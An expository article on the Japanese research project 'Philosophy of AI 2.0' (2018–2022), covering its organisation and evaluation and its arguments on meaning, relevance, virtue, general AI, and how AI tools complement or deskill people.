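# The "Philosophy of AI 2.0" project in Japan's HITE programme, 2018 to 2022

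## Who led the project, and what did it do?

"Philosophy of AI 2.0" was a Japanese research project on what artificial intelligence can and cannot do and how people might live with it. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body, funded it from October 2018 to March 2022. Takayuki Suzuki (鈴木貴之), a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, led the project. JST's official English outline, *Constructing Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence 2.0 for the Coexistence of Human Being*, lists him as principal investigator.

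Suzuki's (鈴木) final report on the project, *研究開発実施終了報告書*, lists Kazuya Matsuura of Toyo University among 22 outside collaborators, as an adviser on the philosophy of well-being. Matsuura led a separate project under the same funding programme, on who is responsible when machines such as self-driving cars act without direct human control.

### The programme behind it

Both projects belonged to the Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), a programme that JST's Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX) started in 2016. Jiro Kokuryo (國領二郎), a professor of policy management at Keio University, headed HITE. RISTEX set it up when Japanese media were full of claims that AI would take people's jobs or overtake human intelligence. HITE's task was to identify possible problems with new information technology while the technology could still be changed, whereas most RISTEX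 programmes at the time looked for solutions to known social problems.

Kokuryo built the programme around the word *najimi*, which means roughly that people and things have grown used to each other. HITE aimed for a society in which people and information technology had reached that state. In *事後評価用資料*, the programme's closing report, Kokuryo (國領, 2023) explains that HITE deliberately left the word undefined and asked each applicant to define it, because fixing a picture of the good society would have meant deciding too early what counted as a problem. In JST's English-language booklet *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem*, he describes the hope as an ecosystem in which technology and people "coevolve while interacting". HITE reached its own definition only near the end, describing *najimi* as a state in which technology develops and people's lives improve together, and in which people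 have the means to resolve conflicts between the technology and the society they want.

In 2018 HITE accepted seven of 50 proposals, including Suzuki's. According to Kokuryo, HITE chose it to build a basic concept, "AI and virtue", that people from different fields could use in talking to each other. The project received 15.88 million yen in direct costs, the least of HITE's 24 research projects. Matsuura's received 20 million, and the largest, a study of AI and the labour market, received 67 million.

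### Why update the older debate?

Philosophers have argued about thinking machines since the early days of AI research. Up to the second AI boom, which peaked in the 1980s, researchers mostly tried to give computers explicit rules and hand-written knowledge, and philosophers argued that this method had limits no amount of engineering would remove. Suzuki calls this debate "philosophy of AI 1.0". It died down when AI research stalled in the 1990s, and Suzuki thinks nobody had properly worked through the problems it raised. A third boom came in the 2010s, built on deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it was an open question which of the old objections still applied.

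Suzuki later explained the change of setting in the preface to a textbook, which Keiso Biblio (2024) has put online. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when AI had missed its early targets, so he asked whether the obstacle was deeper than technical difficulty. Philosophy of AI 2.0 keeps the same main question, what AI can and cannot do, but asks it at a time when AI has exceeded expectations and many people think it has no limits.

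A second reason was the state of public discussion of AI around 2018. People were focused on urgent, concrete matters such as the law on self-driving cars, and on distant ones such as mass unemployment or a superintelligence that nobody can control. Suzuki thought they were neglecting the questions in between: where the obstacles lie to general AI, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person, which kinds of AI are feasible soon, and what society should use them for.

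The project approached these questions through the idea of virtue. Suzuki defines virtue as the ability to see a situation rightly, feel the right emotion about it and, on that basis, act rightly. A kind person, for example, notices that a stranger is in trouble, feels sympathy and helps. Philosophers since ancient Greece have treated this ability as the core of practical intelligence. They have generally held that no set of explicit rules captures it, and that people acquire it by imitating virtuous people and forming good habits.

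Suzuki thought such an old idea could help with AI for two reasons. First, the practical ability that virtue describes seemed to him to be what builders of general AI were trying to create. Second, an account of virtue draws on unspoken know-how, the body and emotion, which philosophers had repeatedly said computers lacked. The older debate had not explained how these things are connected, and Suzuki hoped that work on virtue would. He framed the project around two questions: can AI have virtue, and how can AI help people cultivate it?

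From there the team set itself five goals, most of them with a product attached:

1. Sort out how the main concepts in the debate relate to one another, with virtue at the centre, and publish a concept map and a glossary on a project website.
2. Build the new framework, philosophy of AI 2.0, and publish it as a textbook or introduction that engineers and the general public could read.
3. Classify the possible relations between people and AI, and publish a chart showing how feasible each one is and what its strengths and weaknesses are.
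4. Find out what philosophy and the other humanities can offer AI developers apart from advice on ethics.
5. Bring developers, humanities scholars and the public together through workshops, talks and articles.

### Seven people in three groups

Suzuki was the only member of the first group, whose job was to build the framework. It covered the history of AI research, the older philosophical debate, and what now stands between task-specific AI and general AI.

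Koji Tachibana, who was at Kumamoto University and later at Chiba University, led the group on virtue, with Ryo Uehara of Kansai University. Tachibana worked mostly on moral virtue, and Uehara mostly on intellectual virtues, the traits that make someone a good thinker.

Masayoshi Someya of Takachiho University led the third group, which had four members and studied the "extended mind", the view that thinking can include tools and surroundings as well as the brain. On that view, a person working with an AI system may form a single thinking unit with it, which makes it interesting to ask how the person changes. Takashi Shibata of Hokkai-Gakuen University studied the history of the idea that tools extend human powers. Shigeru Wesugi, an engineer at Waseda University, studied how people lose abilities or overuse a technology once they depend on it. Eisuke Nakazawa, from the University of Tokyo's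 medical school, joined partly for a planned case study of AI in hospitals, which the pandemic prevented.

### Three and a half years of work

The team spent much of its time learning how current AI works. From April 2019 members read a Japanese textbook on deep learning together. From October 2020 they met online to read the fourth edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook, and from April 2021 an introduction to causal inference in statistics. Four AI researchers also gave them talks, but Suzuki could not find enough lecturers. He concedes that members had to rely on their own reading and that this stage took longer than planned.

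The interviews went better, and by January 2022 the team had completed ten, some with people who had taken part in the debates of the 1980s. The interviewees included the philosophers Masayoshi Shibata and Masao Kurosaki and the AI researchers Hitoshi Matsubara, Koichi Hori and Hideyuki Nakashima. Many of the AI researchers thought at the time (2019 to early 2022) that many obstacles to general AI remained. The veterans also recalled that in the 1980s young AI researchers, philosophers and psychologists had met in shared study groups. These groups faded as AI became an established specialism and its younger members had less time for anything outside it.

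The project's busiest year for events was 2019. On 23 March about 80 people came to a symposium at the University of Tokyo's Komaba campus, where Suzuki, Tachibana and Someya spoke alongside Shibata, Kurosaki and Matsubara. A workshop on machine learning at the Philosophy of Science Society's annual meeting in November also drew about 80 people. Later that month five project members travelled to the University of Granada in Spain for a two-day meeting on AI and moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. Only about 15 people attended, but the meeting was the project's main contact with researchers abroad, and Suzuki had won money for it beyond the original budget.

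*令和２年度研究開発実施報告書*, Suzuki's annual report for fiscal 2020, lists a planned follow-up with the Granada team among the activities lost to the pandemic, and Suzuki admits in it that the whole project had fallen somewhat behind. The remaining events moved online and were mostly small. A lecture on how professional shogi players work with game software drew about 30 people in August 2020, and a panel on AI as a tool, at a conference that the University of Twente hosted that November, drew 25 to 30. In January 2021 the team held a workshop on well-being jointly with Matsuura's project. Suzuki's final report, which he submitted in February 2022, gives plans for two research meetings that month, and for a workshop on virtue and AI and a closing symposium in March.

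The project produced two peer-reviewed articles and six others. Wesugi's peer-reviewed article, from a 2019 engineering design conference, analyses the dilemmas of lost ability and overuse. Shibata's, in his own university's journal, connects media studies with psychology. Neither is about virtue, and the work closest to the project's guiding questions appeared without peer review, including Uehara's article on virtue and knowledge and an invited article by Suzuki on the philosophical significance of deep learning. Members also gave 18 conference papers, 15 of them at international meetings. This record is not unusual in philosophy, where books and invited essays count for a lot, but it means that few outside referees had assessed the project's central ideas by the time it ended.

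Suzuki acknowledges that the project was weakest on its original idea, which was to use virtue to tie the other concepts together. This part of the plan did not get enough work. He had taught a graduate seminar on whether explicit rules can capture rationality and had surveyed the related literature, and he intended to continue after the funding ended.

### The official verdict

HITE's management evaluated the project along with five others that ended at the same time. The panel had 13 members: Kokuryo, his deputy Hideaki Shiroyama, nine advisers to the programme and two evaluation specialists. They read the final reports and held hearings on 23 and 24 February 2022, more than a month before the project ended. They drafted their assessments in March and gave the project leaders a chance to correct factual errors before finalising the text in August.

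The review was also not independent, since two of the panel's members, the philosopher Yukihiro Nobuhara and the AI researcher Matsubara, appear among the project's collaborators. Matsubara had also given one of the interviews and spoken at the 2019 symposium. JST's *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2022) shows little sign that these ties made the panel kinder. Its overall verdict is that the project obtained results, but limited ones.

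The panel praised the project's aim most warmly, calling it extremely sound and socially necessary. It thought the two questions about virtue connected philosophy with AI research effectively, and it valued careful work on basic concepts at a time of heavy exaggeration about AI. It also credited the team with reviving interest in AI among Japanese philosophers. The panel gave no figures for this, and the best evidence in the record is probably the two well-attended meetings of 2019. Also in the project's favour, its members had shown that people with no technical training can reach a fair understanding of current AI if they study it in the right order, which the panel wanted them to write down.

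The criticism was mostly about what the project failed to deliver. Suzuki had meant to hire a postdoctoral researcher, but the hire fell through, so the philosophers spent their limited time learning about AI themselves. The concept map and the chart of relations between people and AI, from the first and third goals, did not appear within the project's term. JST's panel found that exchange with engineers and the public had also fallen short, which Suzuki attributes to the pandemic. That is a fair explanation for the second half of the project, but less so for roughly the first 16 months, when the team could meet people freely. The panel also remarked that Suzuki could have asked HITE's managers for help with the shortage of lecturers.

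A more serious complaint was that the panel could see no new philosophical problem from the project, though it thought the team had organised the existing ones well. It asked for questions that only philosophers would think to raise. The effect of information technology on well-being was not in the original plan but came up during the project. Suzuki edited a special journal issue on well-being and argued that the subject deserved a much larger place in debates about technology. That partly answers the panel, but a new field to work in is not quite the same as a new problem about the limits of AI.

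The panel could not consider the project's two main products, because neither existed yet. Keiso Shobo, a Tokyo academic publisher, had approved plans for both books in January 2022, with publication due in spring 2023. The essay collection *人工知能とどうつきあうか* ("How should we live with AI?") came out in 2023. In its preface, Suzuki (2023) returns to the neglected questions that are neither urgent nor far-off, this time asking how people should use AI as a tool. Suzuki's own *人工知能の哲学入門* ("Introduction to the Philosophy of AI") followed in 2024, about a year late. It has 12 chapters, includes advice for teachers on spreading them over a course, and is clearly the textbook promised under the second goal. The 2022 verdict therefore understates what the grant eventually paid for, at least on the second goal. The books do less for the fifth goal, because they don't bring engineers and philosophers together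 in person.

The team also meant its website, which it opened in February 2019, to last. By August 2022 the site held interview records, reading guides, explanations of key terms and lists of literature. JST's panel thought it could become essential reading for anyone working on the philosophy of AI, but found it difficult for ordinary visitors and suggested bringing in a professional communicator. Suzuki planned to keep adding to the site after the funding ended, starting with the unfinished glossary entries and concept map.

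## Can AI understand meaning, judge what matters and have virtue?

In the project's final report, Suzuki reduces the many objections of the older debate to two problems. The problem of meaning is whether a computer can understand the words it processes, and the problem of relevance is whether it can pick out what matters in a situation and ignore the rest. Suzuki thinks both problems remain and that deep learning raises new questions about them.

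### Meaning

The best-known argument about meaning is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out what the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that read like a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

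Suzuki objects that Searle assumes formal rules could produce natural conversation. He also objects to Searle's conclusion that real understanding depends on the biology of the brain, which many philosophers do not accept. Suzuki thinks the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad came closer to the real difficulty with his response to Searle, the symbol grounding problem. A person who knows the word "apple" can also pick up an apple and eat it. A computer that has only definitions can get from "apple" to "fruit" and from "fruit" to "plant", but never from a word to a thing, so it is unclear whether it really understands any of the words.

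This question is more basic because it doesn't depend on Searle's assumptions that the machine converses well and that understanding requires biology. The machine lacks a connection between words and the world, and the question leaves open whether it could acquire one.

Suzuki saw signs of the problem in the AI of the time. The Todai Robot, a program that Japanese researchers built to take university entrance exams, had trouble with certain questions about conversations. But he also saw two developments that might undermine Harnad's argument. In networks that learn to recognise images, the deeper layers come to represent abstract categories such as dog and cat, although no programmer has defined them. In machine translation, a network can represent a sentence internally as a set of numbers and use them to produce the sentence in another language. Here too nobody supplies definitions, and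 single words turn out not to be especially important units.

The translation results have two possible explanations. A system may be able to grasp meaning without grounding, in which case Harnad was wrong about what understanding requires. Or translation may not depend much on the meanings of words, in which case a machine can translate well without understanding anything. Suzuki also raises the possibility that word meaning matters less than people suppose in understanding language generally. He does not choose between the two explanations, and translation quality alone could hardly settle the question, since good translations are consistent with both.

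### Relevance

A self-driving car should normally go at a green light, but it should stop if an ambulance is approaching from the road on the right. A programmer can add rules for ambulances, for police officers waving traffic through, and for a child who has just dropped a ball, but Suzuki doubts that explicit rules could ever cover all such exceptions. A longer list also gives the car more rules to sort through to find the few that are relevant at that moment. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of making a system consider what matters and simply ignore the rest.

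Researchers met a version of this problem with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that followed instructions about coloured blocks in a simulated miniature world. Suzuki explains in his preface to the 2023 essay collection that the method did not carry over to the real world, where an agent would need countless pieces of common sense. People mostly manage this without noticing. Suzuki gives the example of manners in an abstract that JST published for a symposium it then cancelled because of the pandemic. "Be polite to your superiors" is a reasonable rule with endless exceptions, which most people handle fairly well.

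Some philosophers with no particular interest in computers hold that no set of explicit rules can capture virtue, beauty or rationality, a claim they call uncodifiability. Suzuki thinks this claim is closely related to the frame problem. A kind person notices a stranger in trouble without following rules about where to look. Virtue therefore seems to be the ability an AI system would need to solve the frame problem. This argument is the closest the project came to using virtue to unify the older debate.

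One explanation of uncodifiability is that the same feature counts differently in different contexts. Suzuki's case is a colour scheme that makes one painting more beautiful and would spoil another with a different subject. A small invented example shows why this defeats simple rules. Suppose critics score four paintings out of ten:

| | Warm palette | Cool palette |
|---|---|---|
| Festive scene | 8 | 6 |
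| Mournful scene | 4 | 6 |

A rule that gives each feature a fixed number of points must give warm colours the same number in both rows. But warmth adds two points to the festive scene and subtracts two from the mournful one, so no single number fits. A model can fit all four scores if it includes an interaction, a term that counts only when two features occur together. Let W be 1 for a warm palette and 0 for a cool one, and let F be 1 for a festive scene and 0 for a mournful one. The formula 6 − 2W + 4WF then gives all four scores. Another method judges a new painting without such a formula, by finding the most similar paintings that critics have already scored and using those scores.

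Suzuki thinks deep neural networks may capture, at least roughly, some qualities that rules cannot, because they can approximate far more complicated interactions among far more features. Comparing similar cases is also suggestive, because philosophers have long said that people learn virtue from examples.

He gives two reasons for caution. First, judging paintings is a fairly narrow task, whereas a rational decision may have to be logically valid, economically sensible and morally right, and it is unclear whether these models work across such different standards. Second, there may be no correct answers about beauty and goodness for a model to find. People revise their standards when they meet new kinds of paintings or moral cases, so a model that fits past judgements perfectly could still get the next one wrong, and more past data would not obviously help.

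### What would a body add?

Both problems raise the question of whether AI needs a body. Harnad's question suggests that a machine may have to handle apples before it can understand "apple". Dreyfus argued that people avoid the frame problem because they pick up common sense and unspoken know-how by acting in the world. But Suzuki admits that philosophers had never explained concretely how a body solves either problem, and he leaves open whether a body is necessary.

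Someya, who led the project's group on the extended mind, tried to be more specific in an abstract for the same cancelled symposium. He takes "embodiment" to mean, first of all, controlled movement in a particular environment. A walker, for example, adjusts to the surface and slope of the road by using the properties of the ground and of their own legs. Someya thinks robot engineers have taken this more seriously than AI researchers have. His account explains walking well, but it is still far from explaining how people understand a sentence.

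Emotion may be a more promising link. In another of the abstracts, the philosopher Nobuhara discusses patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They reason normally but have dulled emotions, and they can deliberate endlessly over simple choices. Nobuhara thinks they have the frame problem, and that in healthy people emotion makes the relevant things stand out so that a decision can begin. If he is right, an AI system would need emotions or something else that does the same job. He adds that emotions are often mistaken and that reason has to correct them, so a machine that only copied human emotions would copy the mistakes.

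### Task-specific AI and general intelligence

Suzuki's other main conclusion was that AI researchers had produced a kind of intelligence unlike that of animals. Animal intelligence evolved under tight limits on memory and processing, so it finds the best answer available within those limits, which is seldom the ideal one. It evolved for breadth more than for excellence at any one task. Many of the AI systems Suzuki was considering in early 2022 could beat people at one task but do little else.

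In the 2023 preface, Suzuki notes that calling animals' intelligence "general" is slightly misleading, since most animals cannot calculate or use language. But a single animal can perceive, decide and act. "Autonomous intelligence" might be a better name, though he keeps the usual one.

Suzuki asked why AI succeeded at some tasks and struggled with others that looked similar. Neural networks had greatly improved translation, but they could not yet hold an everyday conversation well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. An AI system could beat people at a racing game but could not handle unusual situations on a real road as well as a human driver. His tentative answer is that AI does well where people can state the conditions and the goal exactly. He suggests that this might mean having a suitable scoring function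 or being able to express the task as a formal operation, but he leaves the precise definition to later work.

One route to general AI would be to imitate evolution by building a simple agent that can look after itself and gradually making it more complex. The alternative is to widen the range of task-specific systems or combine several of them. No animal became intelligent that way, and Suzuki thought it far from obvious that it would work. In *The Philosophical Significance of Deep Learning*, Suzuki (2021) makes the same point about deep neural networks, which he describes as specialised. He also writes that their success seems to support connectionism, the theory that networks of simple units produce thought, but that several features of human thought still need explaining.

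Suzuki thought networks would have to apply what they had learned from one task to another, and to learn how to learn. In his annual report for fiscal 2020, he added that general intelligence would probably require a hybrid of neural networks and the older, rule-based methods. Many AI researchers agreed, but it was unclear how to combine the two. In his symposium abstract, Suzuki also wrote that people, unlike deep learning systems at the time, learn from small amounts of data, go beyond past data creatively, and check their own thinking. For example, a person can learn that snap judgements of probability are unreliable, and stop to work the answer out.

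Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, was much more optimistic. In 2019 he wrote that deep learning had already overcome the biggest obstacle, and that most of what remained was to give AI a body and a way of handling symbols. Suzuki had good reason to be less sure, because nobody fully understood why deep learning worked. Standard theory predicted that models with so many adjustable numbers would fit their training data too closely and do badly on new cases, but they did well. Without an explanation for this, researchers could not say where the limits were. That argument weakens confident predictions of failure as much as predictions of success, and Suzuki mostly took this into account. He wrote that no clear route to general AI was known, a weaker claim than Dreyfus's.

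### Could AI have virtue?

Suzuki answers the question that gave the project its theme only indirectly. He expects AI to have difficulty taking over abilities that count as virtues in a broad sense, because people rely on them where nobody can state the goal exactly. This is a judgement about performance, and it doesn't settle whether a machine that performed well would have virtue or would also need to feel the right emotion, as Suzuki's definition requires.

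Uehara approached the question through intellectual virtues, which may be an easier place to start, since being a careful or original thinker seems to depend less on sympathy than being kind does. In August 2019 he presented scenarios in which AI might be intellectually virtuous. That November he gave two talks on whether AI could be creative, treating creativity as a virtue in the broad sense. The virtue group concluded that the traditional list sorts virtues by how they appear, and that they could instead be sorted by their physical basis or by how people learn them. Sorting them by how people learn them might make it easier to ask which virtues a machine could acquire.

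Virtue is hard to attribute to AI because it belongs to the thinker. A machine might produce original work without having the curiosity or good judgement that people admire in an original scientist. Uehara's later work on AI in science, *人工知能・科学・人間のトリロジーの将来* (植原, 2022), discusses the fear that AI will cut people off from science because they often cannot follow how it reaches its results. He says that attempts to build AI that people can understand may fail, but he expects AI to open up new fields of research, such as joint work on brains and AI, that bring people and science closer together.

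### The judgements of 2022 in the light of later AI

Suzuki's judgement about conversation was the first to become outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after he submitted his report. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can now talk fluently about almost anything and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Searle's assumption that a machine could converse naturally was correct, although these machines use learned networks rather than a rule book.

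People still disagree about whether AI understands meaning. *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an article in the newsletter Nonzero, quotes Searle's complaint that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics". It replies that this was arguably true in 1980 but is false of language models, which do have a way of connecting words to meaning. Harnad would presumably ask what that connection consists of, since a model that has learned only how words relate to other words may just have a much better dictionary. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes up his question for models that have learned from text alone yet can answer questions and solve common-sense problems.

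Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from observations of what ChatGPT does and conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Because this objection rests on intentions rather than on contact with the world, as Harnad's did, it would still apply to a robot that picked apples all day unless the robot also had the right intentions.

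Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions, which differ partly over the kind of meaning at issue. Referential meaning links a word to something in the world. Inferential meaning comes from how statements follow from one another, so part of understanding "apple" is knowing that an apple is a fruit. A model could have inferential meaning without grounding, as the first of Suzuki's two readings of translation suggests, and still lack the referential meaning that Harnad asked about. Suzuki was right to leave the matter open, and the two readings now look less opposed than he made them.

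The argument that AI needs a body has become weaker. Language models learned to converse and to handle a good deal of common sense without one, so a body is evidently not necessary for using language well. Whether it is necessary for understanding depends on how the dispute about meaning is resolved.

Suzuki's doubts about driving also need revising. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so computers can deal with many of the exceptions that worried him. But the operators choose and map the areas in advance, and staff can advise a car that gets stuck. These measures make the frame problem more manageable in practice, so the taxis' success doesn't show that a car could cope with any road.

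His description of AI as task-specific is out of date for work with language and symbols. A single model can now write programs, solve advanced mathematical problems and answer graduate-level science questions, and on many such tests the best models match or beat people. Developers trained networks on one narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text, and the networks became able to do a very wide range of tasks. This is much closer to widening a specialised system, the approach Suzuki doubted, than to imitating evolution.

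His contrasts between people and deep learning have held up unevenly. AI systems have found new mathematical results, which is creative in at least one ordinary sense. Newer models also work through problems at length and correct some of their own mistakes. His point about data has held up better, since language models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

His claim that AI does best where people can state the goal exactly now holds only in a weaker form, because AI has mastered everyday conversation, which has no exact goal. It is still easier to train a model, and to show that it has succeeded, on programs, proofs and exam questions, because people can check the answers. Checking whether a model has judged a moral dilemma well is much harder, particularly if Suzuki is right that people revise their standards as they go. High scores on tasks with checkable answers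 are therefore weak evidence that AI has virtue.

Suzuki mentions the excitement over ChatGPT in the preface to his 2024 textbook. In the abstract of a later talk, "人工知能の哲学の現在地点" ("Where the philosophy of AI stands now"), he asks what has become of the old questions. He also asks whether today's AI raises any interesting new philosophical problems, which is what the evaluators had wanted from his project in 2022.

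## Should AI replace human abilities or extend them?

Suzuki separated the question of how people should use AI from what it might become, because AI can be useful long before it has general intelligence. In the project's final report, Suzuki distinguishes three roles for AI. A full substitute could take over all of a person's thinking, which has been the ultimate aim of AI research since it began. A partial substitute takes over a single task, such as driving a car or reading medical scans. A complement adds to what a person can do and leaves the decision to that person.

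Suzuki's example of a complement is the analysis of sales data. Supermarket managers used to rely on experience and a few small sets of figures to decide what to sell, when and at what price. With data on every purchase at every branch, they can plan for each shop in detail. Suzuki compares the analysis to a telescope or microscope, which lets people see what their eyes alone would miss.

### Why prefer the modest roles?

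Suzuki recommended partial substitutes and complements for the near future, mainly because researchers already knew how to build them. He also thought general AI might be less useful than people expect. Any AI has limited memory and computing time, so a system that handled every task might do each one only about as well as a person does, while a specialised system could come close to perfection at its one task. The specialised system wouldn't have to work like a human mind or be a step towards general AI.

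In the preface to the 2023 essay collection, Suzuki says we can see AI as an agent or as a tool. The AI of 2023 will seem unfinished to anyone who wants an agent that could take a human being's place, but those who want a tool that extends human powers, as fire, cars and mobile phones have done, can say that AI research has already achieved a great deal. Suzuki thinks that, for now, it is more important to think about AI as a tool.

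The argument from limited resources is less convincing now, for the same reason that Suzuki's description of AI as task-specific is outdated. The distinction between substitutes and complements is still useful, but it now describes ways of using AI better than kinds of AI. A student can ask the same chatbot to write an essay or to find the weak points in a draft.

Suzuki used medicine to show how people and AI might divide the work, proposing that AI read the scans and a human doctor then choose the treatment in light of the patient's wishes. Reading a scan has a fairly exact goal, but the right treatment may depend on the patient's job, family or fear of surgery, and an AI system choosing it would run into the frame problem. Suzuki expected such a team to do better than a doctor or an AI system alone. He gives no data for this, and the team's performance presumably depends on whether the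 doctor can tell when the AI has misread a scan.

### Unfamiliar mistakes and unreliable explanations

Doctors may find that difficult, because a system that works differently from a person can also fail in ways a person would not. Suzuki's example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people do not notice the change, but enough to make a neural network mistake one object for another. He thinks similar failures will always be possible where the machine's method differs from the human one, however well the machine usually performs.

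Engineers have tried to help with "explainable AI", which gives understandable reasons for a system's outputs. Suzuki warns that the easier an explanation is to follow, the less accurately it may describe what the system computes. For example, an AI system that reads lung scans might highlight one shadow when its result came from thousands of faint features across the whole image. The doctor would then feel more confident without being better at catching errors.

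At a symposium in June 2021, Suzuki argued for separating the problems that AI creates from those that come from humans. His 2023 preface gives an example of the second kind. If a society gives women and minorities a poor education, a hiring algorithm trained on that society's past data may rate them lower. Making the algorithm easier to understand might expose this bias, but it would not remove the cause.

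Complements can do harm even when they work correctly. Suzuki discusses the "nudge agent", a program that lists all of a person's options and helps them picture the likely results. It could improve their decisions, but it could also push them in a particular direction and weaken their autonomy, or give them so much information that they cannot decide. He also considers virtual reality training. It might help people practise acting well, but an army could use it to teach soldiers to attack without hesitation. He therefore thinks people should decide what kind of life and society they want before they choose which tools to build.

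### Can AI help people become virtuous?

Tachibana's group asked when an improvement that someone owes to AI would count as virtue. They listed three main conditions:

- The person understands the reasons for their own judgements and actions and can explain them.
- The new ability adapts to different situations.
- It fits reasonably well with the virtues that the person has acquired in traditional ways.

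A person who is kind only when an earpiece tells them what to say would fail at least the first two.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with the project's own account of virtue, which relies on unspoken know-how. Many kind people would struggle to explain how they knew what to do. The group could reply that it considers only general rules impossible to state, and that giving a reason in a particular case is much easier ("he looked frightened").

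They added conditions for using such technology in society. People should know roughly how the training works and what it aims to do, and should take part only if they consent. There should be some way to undo the change. The content of the training should also respect other ethical outlooks, such as those based on duty or on producing the most benefit. Being able to undo the change protects people who come to regret it, but a kindness that someone can switch off looks less like part of their character.

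In the annual report for fiscal 2020, Suzuki notes that some existing tools arguably strengthen moral or intellectual virtues but could also foster vices.

### The Socratic assistant

Tachibana argued mainly with Francisco Lara of the University of Granada and Jan Deckers of Newcastle University. Their 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, compares three ways AI might make people more moral.

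In "exhaustive" enhancement, the machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out. Lara and Deckers reject this for several reasons. People disagree about which ethical theory the machine should follow, and its designers could make errors. They also deny that a computer can be a moral agent, because they think moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity. A society that always obeyed the machine could not make moral progress, because nobody could challenge its values. People who stopped making moral decisions would also gradually lose the skill.

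In "auxiliary" enhancement, the user chooses the values and the machine works out what they imply. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, for example, imagine an adviser that Catholic experts have designed for people who want to live as good Catholics. Lara and Deckers object that the user still does too little. Users can accept the advice without seeing how it follows from their values, so if the machine broke down they might decide no better than before. The machine also doesn't encourage them to question those values.

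Lara and Deckers therefore want a machine that argues with its user, as Socrates did with the people of Athens. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem, and the machine checks the facts, asks what vague words mean and points out bad logic. It also describes the relevant debates in ethics, and warns users when tiredness, hunger or noise may be affecting their judgement. The user always has the final word. If someone defends one action because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person whatever the consequences, the machine would ask for a further principle that reconciles the two.

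This design would do well on Tachibana's first condition, because the user practises giving reasons. But it is less neutral than Lara and Deckers suggest. They want a system that does not commit users to a ready-made ethical view, yet this one would press users to be consistent. In their own argument against the exhaustive approach, they say that "it is good to be consistent" is a value judgement, not just a truth of logic.

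Tachibana gave his "extended reply" at the Granada meeting in November 2019. Suzuki's final report describes it only as a critical examination of a Socratic, as opposed to Aristotelian, way of cultivating virtue. The contrast points to a difficulty, because virtue in Aristotle's sense includes the right emotions, and someone could win every argument with a Socratic assistant and still not care about a stranger in trouble. Lara and Deckers expect critics to object that their method leaves people's motives unchanged, and they try to answer this objection. Tachibana spoke on AI and moral emotion in Budapest in December 2019, so he evidently thought the subject needed more work.

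Lara (2021) kept to the same position in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human teaching only if it strengthens their capacity to decide for themselves. The dispute over the auxiliary approach was also between colleagues, since the Universidad de Granada lists Deckers and Savulescu as members of Lara's research project on moral enhancement.

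### How tools change their users

Someya's group doubted comparisons of humans and machines that assume neither changes when they work together. At the project's 2019 symposium, Someya argued that philosophers should spend less time on what separates human intelligence from AI and more on how using AI changes human thought and experience. In Granada that November, he went further and called the hybrid of person and machine the proper object of study.

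Kokuryo, the head of HITE, took a similar view in a message for one of the programme's booklets. Kokuryo wanted to think of people and machines as forming a new joint agent, instead of choosing between insisting that humans decide and handing decisions to machines. That makes it harder to say who should be responsible for what the agent does, a problem that Matsuura's project took up.

Takashi Shibata examined the word "extension" and noticed that writers on technology habitually pair it with "substitution", and assume that a person's powers must have grown whenever a device takes over part of their work. In 2020 he compared two old ambitions, artificial intelligence and the "intelligence amplifier", a machine that makes its user more intelligent, which sounds like Suzuki's complement. His group concluded that one should always ask whether an "amplifier" really amplifies anything. A calculator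 complements an accountant's work by making harder sums possible, but it does so by replacing the accountant's own arithmetic.

Shigeru Wesugi used Shibata's analysis to study the abilities people lose when they use technology. *Analysing and Solving the Reduced-Ability and Excessive-Use Dilemmas in Technology Use* (Wesugi, 2019) begins with Plato's story of Theuth, who invented writing and promised that it would improve memory. King Thamus replied that people would stop memorising and become forgetful. In Shibata's reading, Theuth assumed people would always have writing to hand, while Thamus was thinking of what would happen when they did not.

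Wesugi turns this into a simple model in which abilities have levels, from easy to hard. Suppose a person can do levels 1 to 5 unaided. A tool then takes over levels 4 and 5 and adds levels 6 to 8, while the person stays in practice only at levels 1 to 3. Together they reach level 8. If the tool fails, the person drops to level 3, two levels below where they started, but nobody notices this loss while the tool works.

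With overuse, by contrast, a tool can become so familiar that people regard its power as their own and stop noticing that they are using it. Wesugi's examples include email, which is so convenient that it creates more work, and energy-saving lamps, which people install in so many places that the savings disappear. He also cites an old man in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* who refuses a device for lifting water because he fears that relying on it would change his character.

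One remedy for lost ability is to make sure the tool never fails, but a tool that is always available is easier to overuse. Japan's natural disasters have also shown that even gas and electricity can fail. Wesugi prefers tools that help only at a person's limit. His team built a device for construction workers that takes only the heaviest part of a load and leaves the rest to their muscles. He suggests countering overuse with spending limits, supervision by other people and nudges towards better habits. Suzuki, however, worried that nudges would weaken autonomy, and the project never worked out which nudges are acceptable.

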